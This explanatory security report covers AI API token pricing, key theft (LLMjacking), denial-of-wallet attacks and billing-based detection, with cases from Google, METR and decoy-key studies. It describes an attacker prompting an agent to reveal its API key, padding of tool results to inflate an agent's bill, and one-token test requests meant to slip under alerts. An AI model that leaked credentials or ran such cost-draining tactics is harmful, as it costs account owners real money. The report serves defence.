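# Spending Alerts and Budget Caps as Security Controls for AI APIs

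## How AI API use is billed and how it is abused

Most businesses use large language models through an application programming interface (API). The customer's program sends text to the servers of a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the model returns text, and the provider bills the customer for each exchange. Anyone who can send requests through the customer's account can therefore add to the bill. A sudden rise in spending may be the first sign that someone has stolen access to an account, and a spending limit can stop the loss before anyone knows how the theft happened. How well these controls work depends on what the bill measures and who sees it.

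### Tokens and prices

Providers charge by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts one token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word, though the count varies with the language and the type of content. Input tokens are everything the customer sends, including instructions, documents and the earlier turns of a conversation. Output tokens are what the model writes, and they cost more. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for the model of that name.

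Cached input has its own price. Many applications begin every request with the same long text, such as a product manual, and the provider can keep the processed form of that text instead of processing it again. For GPT-6.2 Astra, reading cached tokens costs $0.40 per million, a twentieth of the ordinary input price. Storing the text costs more than ordinary input, at $10 per million tokens for 30 minutes or $20 for 12 hours.

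OpenAI calculates the charge for a request by multiplying the number of tokens in each category by that category's rate and adding the results. For example, a customer-support chatbot might send GPT-6.2 Astra an 8,000-token manual that is already cached and 2,000 tokens of new conversation, and the model might return a 1,000-token answer.

| Part of the request | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
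|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 8,000 | $0.40 | $0.0032 |
| New input | 2,000 | $8.00 | $0.0160 |
| Output | 1,000 | $40.00 | $0.0400 |
| Total | 11,000 | | $0.0592 |

The request costs just under six cents. The answer makes up one eleventh of the tokens and about two thirds of the cost. Without caching, the same request would cost 12 cents. On Claude Fable 5.2, which charges $0.20 per million cached tokens, the same token counts would cost 5.76 cents.

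Token counts are therefore a poor guide to cost. Eleven thousand tokens of GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than half a cent if all of them are cached input and 44 cents if all of them are output, a hundredfold difference. The choice of model and speed widens the range further. GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, costs a quarter as much as Astra for every category of token, while OpenAI's "Ultrafast" processing costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait. The sender picks the model and speed, within any limits the account's owner has set, so a thief can pick the expensive ones. Some charges do not depend on tokens. Both companies charge $10 per thousand web searches on top of the token charges, and Anthropic bills its managed agents at $0.08 per hour of running time.

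Agents, which are programs that let a model call tools and act on the results over many steps, add another complication. A single task may take dozens of requests, and each request usually carries the whole history of the task with it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, wrote the list-price cost of such a session as a sum over its model calls:

C = Σ (pᵢ × input rate + oᵢ × output rate)

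Here pᵢ and oᵢ are the input and output tokens of call i. If the first prompt has P tokens and every tool result adds T more, then N calls consume N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T input tokens, not counting anything else added to the prompt. With a first prompt of 2,000 tokens and tool results of 1,000 tokens each, ten calls consume 65,000 input tokens and twenty calls consume 230,000, about three and a half times as many. Caching lowers the price of the repeated tokens but not their number. Zhang and colleagues treat this growth as a normal result of maintaining continuity in honest work, so a steep rise in an agent's spending is not in itself evidence of an attack.

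### Keys, projects and bills

A program identifies itself to the API with an API key, a secret string sent with each request. The provider charges the request to the key's owner, even if someone else sent it. Large customers divide their accounts. At OpenAI, the organization represents the whole customer and can contain several projects, such as one for each application.

These divisions determine how finely anyone can see or limit use. OpenAI sets rate limits for organizations and projects, not for individual users, according to its guide to rate limits. If a company runs a public chatbot on one key, requests from all its visitors, perhaps a hundred thousand people, count against the same project. If one visitor is responsible for half the cost, the company needs its own records to find out which one.

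Bills for AI use can show less detail when customers buy through a cloud company. Customers can get Claude models on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, where the cloud company sends the invoice. Anthropic also runs its own service on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and bills for it through Amazon's marketplace. It converts the dollar value of the customer's tokens into "Claude Consumption Units" at one cent each and reports the number of units to Amazon every hour. The AWS bill combines all of this usage in a single line. Anthropic provides a real-time breakdown in its own console, but Amazon's cost tool shows only the total, so an accountant who watches the cloud bill can notice that the total has doubled without being able to tell which model or application is responsible. Anthropic bills for the service in arrears and offers no prepaid credits, so there is no prepaid balance to limit spending.

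### Stolen keys, denial of wallet and model extraction

The simplest form of abuse is using a stolen API key. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, a term that also covers the use of stolen cloud credentials. The thief wants the model's output, for personal use or resale, and runs up the victim's bill as a side effect. The thief's requests appear on the victim's account alongside the victim's own.

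A denial-of-wallet attack aims to run up the victim's bill. Zhang and colleagues describe the general mechanism as an adversary cheaply triggering the use of resources that the provider bills to a victim. The attacker needs no key, because the victim's own application makes the expensive calls. For example, someone might flood a public chatbot with long questions. Zhang and colleagues studied a less obvious route, in which the attacker controls the results that an outside tool returns to the victim's agent. The attacker pads those results with extra text, the agent keeps them in its history, and the provider charges for them again at each later step. The study assumes that the attacker already controls the tool and does not have the victim's credentials. It shows that the attack is possible, but does not estimate how common such attacks are or examine what would motivate them.

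Model extraction harms a different victim, the model's provider. The attacker sends a model many queries to recover its parameters or, more often today, to train another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The provider loses some of the value of the model it paid to develop, but it usually still receives payment for the tokens, because the attacker buys them like any other customer. An attacker who sends a million requests of the size worked out above pays $59,200, which looks like ordinary revenue in the provider's accounts.

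| Abuse | Who pays | Who can see the spending | Does it look unusual to them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a stolen key | The key's owner | The owner and the provider | Often, to an owner who knows the account's normal use; less so in a large or fast-growing account |
| Denial of wallet | The operator of the attacked application | The operator and the provider | The total may, but single requests can pass for ordinary use of the application |
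| Model extraction | Usually the copier | The copier and the provider | Usually not; the account resembles that of a heavy customer |

Who pays matters more for detection than which technique is used. A thief's use appears on the bill of a victim who must pay or dispute it and who knows roughly what the account should cost, so the victim has a reason to investigate and a baseline for comparison. In extraction, the attacker is usually the paying customer and already knows what the spending is for, while the provider sees an account that pays its invoices. A budget cap set by that customer does not help. Any control has to come from the provider, which must judge the queries themselves or compare many accounts with each other.

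These kinds of abuse can overlap. Someone copying a model may use stolen keys, in which case the keys' owner pays for the copying and may notice it. An attacker can also use a stolen key to run up the owner's bill out of spite. An account owner's ability to detect abuse depends on whose account is billed, regardless of the attacker's motive.

### Rate limits, spend alerts and hard caps

Providers offer several controls that people easily confuse, and only some of them concern money.

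A rate limit restricts how quickly a customer can use the API. OpenAI limits requests per minute and tokens per minute, among other measures, and the customer is stopped on reaching any one of these limits. In the guide's example, a customer allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens per minute reaches the limit after 20 requests, even if each uses only 100 tokens. The API then returns an error, and the program can try again after a short wait. OpenAI says it uses rate limits to protect against abuse, keep access fair for other customers and manage the load on its servers.

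A rate limit is a weak protection against financial loss. At 150,000 tokens per minute, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $1.20 a minute if every token is uncached input and $6 a minute if every token is output. That comes to between $1,728 and $8,640 a day, or between about $52,000 and $259,000 over 30 days, without exceeding the limit. OpenAI also moves customers into higher usage tiers automatically as their total credit purchases pass certain thresholds, and higher tiers generally bring higher rate limits. A growing customer can therefore become exposed to faster losses without having asked for a higher limit.

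OpenAI can also return an error when traffic grows too quickly, even if it is within the per-minute limits. It advises customers who have reached a million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. Someone who followed that advice could still increase traffic fivefold in an hour.

A spend alert is a message sent when spending reaches a set amount. It does not stop further spending, so its value depends on how soon it arrives and whether somebody reads it and acts, which may not happen at night or on a weekend. OpenAI also offers an alert for sustained use close to a rate limit, but a slow theft can continue for weeks without triggering it.

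A hard cap is a spending limit at which the provider, or a server that the customer places in front of the provider, refuses further requests. It is the only one of these controls that limits the total loss, and it does so only approximately because costs can take time to appear in the figures that the cap relies on. Once spending reaches the cap, legitimate requests fail along with the attacker's. Zhang and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for agents. Without a budget, a denial-of-wallet attack keeps adding costs, while with one, it can exhaust the authorized amount and interrupt the task. Most companies would accept the risk of an outage to avoid an unlimited bill for an experimental project, but many would not for their main product.

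The terms for these limits vary between providers and even within one provider's documentation. OpenAI sets an "approved monthly usage limit" for each organization, separate from the spend limits that customers can configure for an organization or a project. Neither divides the budget among the people who use the customer's application. OpenAI advises customers to set a daily, weekly or monthly usage limit for each user, and to consider a hard cap or manual review for users who exceed it. Per-user limits are the most useful of these limits against denial of wallet through a public application, because one hostile visitor could use up a project-wide cap and shut out everyone else.

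### From cloud computing to language models

The idea of attacking a victim's bill predates the sale of language models by the token. In November 2008, security architect Christofer Hoff published a blog post on what he called economic denial of sustainability, or EDoS. The bibliography of *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) lists the post among the early works on the subject. Cloud companies had begun to charge for computing power by use, and Hoff saw that this made customers' bills a target. Fortaine (2010), in *Re: OBESEUS*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, reproduced a passage from Hoff's blog comparing the attack with distributed denial of service, in which many machines overwhelm a website until it fails. Hoff called the older attack "blunt force trauma" and the new one "death by a thousand cuts". In his example, a network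 of hijacked computers visits an online shop and never buys anything. Each visit is a legitimate request, and the shop pays its cloud provider for the extra capacity without earning revenue to offset it.

Hoff also explained why such an attack would be hard to notice, and his reasons apply to AI with little change. Most applications did not link requests to completed purchases, so their owners could not separate useful traffic from waste, and cloud providers generally could not see inside applications they did not own.

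When Cohen (2009) raised EDoS on a cloud-computing forum in *Cloud Attack*, participants replied that the problem was older than the internet, and Hoff himself agreed that it was "not particularly new". The better objections concerned who was responsible for preventing it. One participant compared EDoS with click fraud, in which someone clicks on advertisements to waste the advertiser's money. He argued that search companies had accepted the job of fighting click fraud and that an advertiser could lose only what it had prepaid, whereas Amazon had left customers to protect themselves. Another participant said that, according to a talk, most sudden launches of large numbers of Amazon servers came from software errors, not attacks. Hoff answered that most businesses lack the resources of Yahoo or eBay and simply expect their provider to detect such problems for them. The threat was still hypothetical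 at that stage, and *How to Blow Up a Cloud* (2009), a blog post from the following week, says its author knew of no actual case.

By 2011 researchers were studying the same kind of attack as "fraudulent resource consumption". The term "denial of wallet" became associated with serverless computing, in which a customer uploads small functions and the cloud company runs as many copies as incoming events require, charging for what runs. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defined the attack as "forced financial exhaustion" and argued that it could get past defences built for ordinary denial of service. Because a serverless application scales rapidly, it keeps working under attack and the bill keeps growing, whereas a conventional server slows down or fails, which limits the cost. The same researchers later built a classifier for attack traffic and a simulator that generates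 synthetic attack data.

Language models fit this pattern closely, and the standard catalogues of security risks now include it. The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a community organization that publishes widely used lists of common vulnerabilities, ranks "Unbounded Consumption" tenth (LLM10) in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba et al., 2026) summarizes the entry as a cause of instability or excessive resource costs, and matches it to the older categories of resource exhaustion and economic denial of service. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, lists attacks on availability ("Denial of ML Service") separately from attacks that drive up the victim's costs ("Cost Harvesting", AML.T0034).

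Security products do not always maintain that separation. *Potential denial of wallet abusing AI services*, Palo Alto Networks' documentation for one of its alerts, cites the OWASP entry and both MITRE techniques. However, the alert responds to a sudden spike in requests to a model, and the documentation describes the attacker's goal as disrupting or shutting down the service, with no mention of the bill. An attacker could run up a large bill without causing a spike by sending a few very expensive requests or spreading many cheap ones over a month.

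## What stolen keys have cost and how the theft was noticed

Most of the thefts that victims and investigators have described caused a spike in spending, and a few of the spikes were very large. The thief's access lasted 40 minutes in one case and three weeks in another, depending partly on the account's normal use.

### Google and Mandiant's cases

The largest published losses appear in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), a 2 November report by Google's Threat Intelligence Group and its incident-response business, Mandiant. Mandiant had responded to several thefts that year at financial, retail, technology and transportation companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Mandiant's work involved several cloud companies and model providers, so the problem is not confined to one platform.

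In some incidents, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day. At some organizations, the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the thief's access, according to passages quoted in The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). Google contrasted these thefts with cryptojacking, in which an intruder mines cryptocurrency on a victim's computers and the cost builds gradually.

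The thieves most often got in with a stolen cloud credential, such as the key to a service account (an identity used by a program instead of a person). Such a credential often gives a thief more access than an API key for a model. According to *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of the report, some attackers activated paid models themselves and kept changing temporary accounts to get around limits. A company that has never used AI models may have no alerts for them. Google advises customers to watch for the sudden activation of AI services as well as high spending.

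A group Google tracks as UNC6993 broke into a cloud account through a misconfigured service account key and used it to reach a model API. The group also tried to create more keys, and the charges soon passed $100,000. The same group ran a fake sign-up page that tricked people into pasting in data from their logged-in sessions. The data contained an active access token (here a login credential, not a unit of text), which let the group bypass passwords and multi-factor authentication.

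Another group collected API keys from public GitHub repositories and tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. Antipov explains that hackers do this by limiting the model's reply to one token. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, a request with 20 input tokens and one output token costs about a fiftieth of a cent. No practical spending threshold would catch that, but such requests are unusual enough to look for, and Google recommends doing so.

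### Jet Night and the resale of access

Google found that the people who sell stolen access are often not the people who stole it. The resellers, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", collect stolen keys from many victims and forward their own subscribers' requests through intermediate servers.

One of these services, Jet Night, sells an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month that supposedly includes the most advanced models. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a comparable legitimate subscription would cost between $100 and $250, and that Google infers from this gap that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. The inference is reasonable, because $60 pays for only about a thousand short chatbot exchanges on GPT-6.2 Astra, at just under six cents each, and a subscriber running agents could use that much in a day.

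A thief who supplied Jet Night with keys made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, or more than 17 a second. Antipov reports Google's estimate that the victim incurred almost $1 million in token costs through Jet Night. That estimate may not match an invoice and may cover more than the eight hours. If the whole cost arose in those eight hours, the calls cost over $100,000 an hour and just under $2 each. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, $2 buys 250,000 tokens of uncached input or 50,000 tokens of output, which suggests the calls came more from agents resending long histories than from people typing questions.

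The victim's loss was equal to about 16,000 monthly subscriptions. Jet Night could have had far fewer customers than that, because a reseller that pays nothing for tokens has little reason to limit their use. A reseller also already has customers to use each new key, which helps explain how spending can rise so quickly. Unit 42, the threat-research team of Palo Alto Networks, calls such services "transfer stations". It responded to cases in which attackers connected stolen credentials to a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before the attacks were discovered and contained. Some of these may be cases that Google also describes, so adding the two sets of losses could count the same theft twice.

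Press accounts include little about how the victims described by Google noticed the thefts. Jet Night has announced several outages on its Telegram channel, and Google thinks they probably happened because victims discovered the thefts and revoked their keys. In another case, an attacker registered a domain resembling the name of one of the victim's internal servers and used it to pass the company's AI access to a resale operation called newapi.pro. This drained the company's quotas. Employees whose requests suddenly fail may therefore notice a theft before the finance department does, if they recognize the failures as a sign of one.

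### Sysdig's estimates from 2024

The figure of $100,000 a day is older than Google's cases. Sysdig, a cloud security company, described LLMjacking in 2024 and put the possible cost to a victim at more than $46,000 a day with Claude 2.x, then one of Anthropic's leading models. The figure later rose to more than $100,000 a day for the more expensive Claude 3 Opus. Rankiteo's *AWS and Operation Bizarre Bazaar Victims* repeats both numbers as what these models "can" cost. Both are worst-case calculations rather than actual bills, because Sysdig assumed that a thief would use the model all day, as heavily as the account's quotas allowed.

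Sysdig's researchers also observed actual use in July 2024, when 80,000 calls in three hours cost the victim between $24,000 and $30,000, according to the trade publication MSSP Alert. The range suggests that the cost was estimated from the calls rather than taken from an invoice. It comes to between 30 and 38 cents a call, or $8,000 to $10,000 an hour. Had that pace continued for a full day, the cost would have been around $200,000, twice the higher of the two worst-case figures. In 2026 Google added evidence that victims had actually incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a day.

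The Sysdig researchers thought such misuse would be hard to detect. Cryptocurrency mining makes a processor work in a recognizable way, but a thief calls the model just as an honest user does, and honest users vary greatly in how often they call it. Sysdig has since advised security teams, as well as finance teams, to review unexpected increases in model use and cloud spending. A finance team may not know whether a charge came from a developer's large test, and a security team has no reason to investigate a charge it never sees.

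### The METR theft and free credits

The most detailed account by a victim comes from METR (2026), a research organization that tests the capabilities of AI models. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately made the server reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. The application was "vibe-coded" (written by an AI model with little human checking), and a flaw in it silently disabled the login, so anyone could get in for several days.

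METR suspects the attacker searched recently registered websites for names suggesting language models or agents. After finding the server, the attacker prompted one of the agents to reveal its API key and installed another key to keep access to the machine. The stolen API key worked only for publicly available models, and METR found no sign that the attacker had reached anything more sensitive.

Over three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, or almost $29,000 a day on average. The developer of the models had given METR the credits for free. METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed sooner:

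- Its staff were used to very heavy token use and to strange rate-limit errors, many of them spurious, especially when testing models before release.
- Its internal dashboard did not show rate-limited requests to all users.
- METR was not paying for the tokens, so there was no natural ceiling on spending, and at the time it could not put a spending limit on a key of this kind.

The third reason applies to any organization that uses free or promotional credits. If an alert is based on the amount owed after credits, that amount stays at zero while the credits last, however many tokens a thief uses. There is also no unusual invoice or failed card payment to notice. A small grant would run out, legitimate requests would fail, and someone would probably investigate, but METR's credits lasted throughout the theft.

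METR could put a dollar value on the stolen use afterwards, which means that someone had recorded the tokens. An alert based on tokens multiplied by list prices could therefore have worked even though the bill was zero. It is less certain that the alert would have helped, because METR's own experiments also produced large increases in usage and its staff had learned to disregard many of the errors.

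METR discovered the theft when staff realized that a large increase in model use was not part of an evaluation. They traced the use to the researcher's server, replaced the credentials and alerted the company that had provided the credits. In its statement, METR mentions no earlier warning from that company, even though the company was bearing the cost. METR has since added spend alerts to keys "where possible" and begun monitoring for unusual key use. In May 2026 it faced a second, sustained attack from people who appeared to want money and may have wanted access to frontier models. METR found no evidence that they had obtained non-public data.

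### Small accounts

Small developers have a much clearer baseline of normal spending, but they can afford to lose much less. A small company in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on AI. In February 2026 someone used its Google Cloud key to generate text and images with Google's Gemini models, and in about two days the bill reached $82,314. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports a roughly 455-fold increase, but that compares two days of theft with a month of normal spending. Daily spending rose nearly 7,000-fold, from $6 to about $41,000. One of the developers called it "obvious abuse", but they learned of it only after the surge. By early March Google had not reduced the bill, and Tech Newsday reports that the team was still trying to find out how the key had leaked.

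Thieves may use a key that its owner does not think of as an AI key. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that the security company Truffle Security had found 2,863 working Google keys on the public internet that could also call Gemini. By default, a new Google Cloud key worked for every service enabled in the project. A developer could publish a key that did little more than identify the project for billing, and it could later give strangers access to an expensive model.

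Another victim described an even faster theft in *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a post on Google's developer forum. The key belonged to a prototype that had been idle since November 2025, and it was exposed in the code that the application sends to visitors' browsers. On 28 April 2026 someone used it to run up about $6,000 in charges in 40 minutes. Google's automated systems did not suspend the project until shortly afterwards, even though a spike is easiest to detect when an account has had no spending.

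Tom's Hardware reported that a Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget woke up to an $18,000 bill. An attacker had found a forgotten API key that was public and used it to send 60,000 requests, at an average of 30 cents each. Providers recommend setting a budget, but the customer's budget did not prevent the loss.

The average rate of spending in these cases does not predict how long the theft lasted.

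| Case | Duration | Cost | Average cost per hour | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet Night's victim | Under 8 hours of calls | Almost $1 million | Over $100,000, if all within those hours | Not stated in the press accounts |
| Burst seen by Sysdig | 3 hours | $24,000–$30,000 | $8,000–$10,000 | Sysdig's researchers observed the calls |
| Idle Gemini prototype | 40 minutes | About $6,000 | About $9,000 | Google's systems suspended the project |
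| Mexican developers | About 2 days | $82,314 | About $1,700 | The developers found the surge |
| METR | 3 weeks | About $600,000 in free credits | About $1,200 | Staff realized the use was not their own |

The thieves spent at similar hourly rates at METR and the Mexican company, but the METR theft lasted about ten times as long. The Mexican developers could recognize the abuse as soon as they saw the figures, while at METR $29,000 a day of unexplained use could be mistaken for research.

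### What happens to a key after it leaks

Victims usually learn about a theft late and must reconstruct how it began, but researchers can observe the beginning by leaking keys on purpose. *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (Markovic, 2026) describes a four-month study in which Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University did this. They published 300 container images, which are software packages that others can download and run. Each contained a copy of nginx, a common web server, with decoy AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic keys added. They put the first 100 on Docker Hub, the best-known public registry, and spread the other 200 over eight registries. They did not advertise any of the images.

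In the first round, someone used more than half of the AWS keys within a minute of publication, 93 percent within five minutes and all of them within 15 minutes. The median time to first use was 51 seconds, and the shortest was 7.86 seconds. Docker Hub's download count lags by five to six minutes, so an owner watching it would usually have learned of the first download after a bot had used the key. Across the study, the AWS keys were used for over 140,000 calls from more than 5,000 internet addresses. Almost every bot first queried AWS to identify the key's owner, and about half of the addresses sent no other kind of request.

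Thieves used the OpenAI and Anthropic keys differently. There were small bursts of use after the researchers published each image, and the OpenAI keys then went quiet for several weeks. About a month after the last publication, one OpenAI key received 143 requests in less than 24 hours, which used over 18 million input tokens and emptied the account. Thieves drained the Anthropic keys in a single day, after the researchers updated the images on the eighth day. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis speculate that the quiet period for the OpenAI keys is the time it takes to resell a working key and for the buyer to start using it. This fits the division of labour that Google found.

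The 143 requests averaged about 126,000 input tokens each, or 18 million in total, which would cost $144 at $8 per million. An alarm that counted requests would have registered about six an hour, which would not stand out in most applications. An alarm based on tokens or cost would have registered a jump from almost no usage to enough to empty the account. The small balance limited the loss, so the experiment shows how quickly thieves use stolen keys but not how much they would take from a large account.

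In the second round, the researchers restricted the permissions of some OpenAI and Anthropic keys. None of those keys received a call that consumed tokens, and the researchers conclude that the bots can tell restricted keys from open ones. This is encouraging for owners who restrict their keys, but the thieves had plenty of open keys, so the result does not show what they would do if most keys were restricted.

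*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), by a security researcher writing as hrbrmstr, describes a smaller experiment in which a thief acted just as quickly. The researcher planted fake AWS credentials on decoy servers. Over six days, one operator using six machines rented from Google took 53 of them and tried each on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, within ten seconds of stealing it. The operator chose the cheapest text-generating model available there, so the attempts would have cost almost nothing. The researcher still detected them because the credentials were set up to send an alert when used. Such decoys have no legitimate use, so a single request reveals a thief without a baseline for comparison.

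### AI agents that search for keys

By late 2026 thieves were also using AI agents to find keys. In November, Amazon's threat intelligence team reported that attackers were using ARTEX, an open-source AI tool that automates penetration testing, against AI applications exposed to the internet. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* identifies two of the targets as LiteLLM, a gateway (a server that forwards requests from a company's applications to model providers and counts the cost), and Dify, a platform for building AI applications. Both can store the keys that charge usage to their owners' accounts with model providers. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) also lists One API and Open WebUI among the products whose owners should check their settings.

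Amazon observed the attacks through MadPot, its network of decoy servers, so the report does not include victims' bills or how long detection took. Gateways are attractive targets because a single gateway may hold keys for several providers. Many companies also use them to track and limit spending. A thief who copies a provider's key from a gateway can call the provider directly, so the company's bill from the provider rises while the gateway's records show nothing unusual.

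Other investigators have found ARTEX in actual intrusions. In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, written for the security company Wiz, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) report that ARTEX and similar tools are driving a surge in cloud break-ins. An earlier Wiz post, *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), lists at least nine such platforms that disclosed incidents in October 2026 and adds three more from the first days of November. It links the series of attacks to LLMjacking "at scale" but gives no dollar figure. Customers often store their keys on these platforms, so they can lose a key without having made a mistake.

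### Which thefts become known

Nearly all of the cases with dollar figures became public because someone noticed a large loss. Companies call in Mandiant or Unit 42 when they already know or suspect that something is wrong. Small developers post on forums when they are disputing a bill, and journalists are more likely to write about an $82,000 bill than a small one. METR had no bill to dispute and chose to publish, but it also discovered the theft because the usage was large.

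A thief who took $50 a month from a company that spends $20,000 a month would probably not appear in any of these sources. The company's normal spending varies by far more than that, and a $50 loss would not justify hiring an investigator. The published cases are therefore little help in describing the typical theft. They include only detected thefts, so they can't be used to estimate how common such small thefts are or what share of all thefts victims detect. The reported durations are probably too short because they leave out thefts that are still going on.

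Counts of exposed keys suggest many opportunities for theft. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets of all kinds on public GitHub pages in 2025, with leaked secrets for AI services up 81 percent. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) identified 1,748 valid keys for 14 popular services on public websites. These numbers should not be read as counts of thefts, because many leaked secrets no longer work, and some cloud companies automatically disable keys they find in public or notify the owners. In the Stony Brook study, bots tried every AWS key in the first round, but those keys were in new images on a registry that bots constantly watch. The result may not hold for keys on an old web page.

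Decoy keys avoid part of the selection problem because researchers see every use of them, including tests that cost almost nothing. However, a decoy account has little money to take and no legitimate traffic to mask a thief's use, so researchers cannot use it to measure how often thieves take small amounts from busy accounts over a long period.

A stolen credential can go unnoticed for weeks before it costs its owner anything. Blackpanda, an incident-response company, investigated an intrusion at a logistics group in Singapore. Staff had shut down a machine just as the intruder was starting to run AI models on the group's account. The intruder had entered with a live login session, and the records showed no successful or failed login. Blackpanda later found that a criminal marketplace had offered the credential for sale a month earlier, in May 2026, without the group's knowledge. A spending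 alert would not have revealed the theft during that month because there were no unauthorized charges yet.

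## How unusual spending is detected

A spending detector compares recent spending with a baseline, the expected spending for an account, key or user at that time, and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. The detection delay, the time from the start of abuse to the first alarm, depends on the statistical test and its input data, which may be a day old or may mix a thief's spending with that of many honest users.

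### Token counts and billing records

Providers count tokens as they serve requests but calculate the final charge later, after applying discounts and credits. Customers can monitor either the token counts, which are usually more detailed, or the billing records, which match the invoice.

Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API*, the documentation for its reporting tools, gives five minutes as the usual delay before usage and cost data appear. A customer can get token counts for every minute, broken down by API key, model or workspace (Anthropic's name for a division of an account). Dollar costs come only as daily totals, which the customer can break down by workspace but not by key. To find out what one key has cost in the past hour, the customer has to multiply the key's token count in each category by the list price for that category.

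OpenAI's *Usage* lists separate token counts for cached input, new input and output, and customers can group them by project, user, key or model. OpenAI also reports dollar costs by project and key, but not by user.

Anthropic's token and cost reports each leave out some spending. The token report omits the cost of running code, and the cost report omits "Priority Tier" use, which is billed differently. Customers who buy Anthropic's own service through AWS cannot fetch either report with a program, so they cannot use them for automatic alarms.

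If a customer has a 20 percent discount, an estimate at list prices is 25 percent above the invoice. This does no harm as long as the baseline contains the same error, but a detector that compared today's estimate with last month's invoice would find a false 25 percent rise. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, Google bases some budget alerts on list prices, without subtracting discounts or credits, because it can calculate those figures much sooner than actual costs. Ignoring credits also means that these alerts count stolen usage even when free credits like METR's cover it.

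### Billing lag

Billing lag is the time between a request and its cost appearing in the data a detector uses. AWS's detector uses cost data that can be up to 24 hours old. Google usually reports actual costs within a day but sometimes takes longer. Microsoft usually takes between 8 and 24 hours, according to its *Understand Cost Management data*. It updates its estimates six times a day and may not finalize them until 72 hours after the billing period ends.

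Many companies export billing records to a database or to another company's cost-management software, which can add further delay. Google does not guarantee when exported records will arrive, according to Google Cloud's *Understand the Cloud Billing data tables in BigQuery*. In January 2026 they were very late. *GCP Billing Delay* (2026), a notice from Harness, a software company that relies on the exports, dates the start of the problem to about 10 January. Google resolved it on 18 January. Cloudability, another such company, reported in *GCP outage affecting Billing Data Export to Big Query* (2026) that on 16 January the data for Google's European region still ended at 13 January. A detector using the exports could have had no record of a theft that week until after the theft ended.

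Late records can also make a detector miss a spike altogether. Broadcom's *Anomaly Detection report did not consider a spike on a certain day* describes this problem in CloudHealth, its cost-management product. AWS may deliver some November records well into December. If they reveal a spike on 19 November, CloudHealth's detector does not raise an alarm, because it checked that date before the records arrived.

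Third-party cost-monitoring products differ widely in speed. In Datadog's cost product, the last full day of data is typically two or three days old. DoiT, another cost-management company, reports most billing anomalies within 12 hours and also checks real-time usage data every 30 minutes.

The cost of the lag depends on how fast the thief spends. A one-day lag costs $150 if the thief spends $150 a day, but it would have cost the Mexican developers about $41,000. When a theft is fast, fresher data saves more money than a better statistical test, because almost any test will detect the spike once the figures arrive. The choice of test matters more when a theft is slow, because it may take weeks to stand out from ordinary variation.

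### Attribution by key, user and model

A large theft from one key can go unnoticed in a company's total spending. Suppose a company has 100 keys, each averaging $1,000 a day with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of $150. If a key's daily spending follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), it falls within one standard deviation of the average on about two days in three.

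A thief who doubles the spending on one key adds $1,000 a day, which is nearly seven standard deviations for that key, so almost any test of the key's spending would catch it on the first day. But the company's total rises by only 1 percent, from $100,000 to $101,000. If the keys vary independently, much of the variation cancels out and the total has a standard deviation of $1,500 (150 × √100), so the theft adds only two thirds of a standard deviation. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average total would take about 102 days on average to go off, and by then the thief would have spent about $102,000. In practice the delay would probably be longer, because keys that serve the same customers rise and fall together, which makes the total more variable.

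A fall in other spending can hide a theft. AWS gives the example of storage costs spiking on the same day that computing costs fall by the same amount. A monitor that tracks the account's total spending misses the spike, but one that tracks each service separately detects it.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports cost allocation by IAM user and role* (2026) announced in April that customers could divide their Bedrock costs by the identity that made each call, which may be a person or a program. Without this breakdown, according to AWS, the costs appear as a single line item even when several teams share an account. To group costs by team or project, customers must first label the identities and activate the labels in the billing console.

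The billing breakdown is still too coarse to follow a theft hour by hour. According to AWS's *Track usage and costs in Amazon Bedrock*, the most detailed billing record gives the daily cost of each type of usage. Bedrock's invocation logs record the tokens in every request, but customers must convert them to dollars themselves. When users go through a gateway, Bedrock records the gateway as the caller for all of them. A company can tell them apart by having the gateway use a separate session for each user or attach the user's name to each request.

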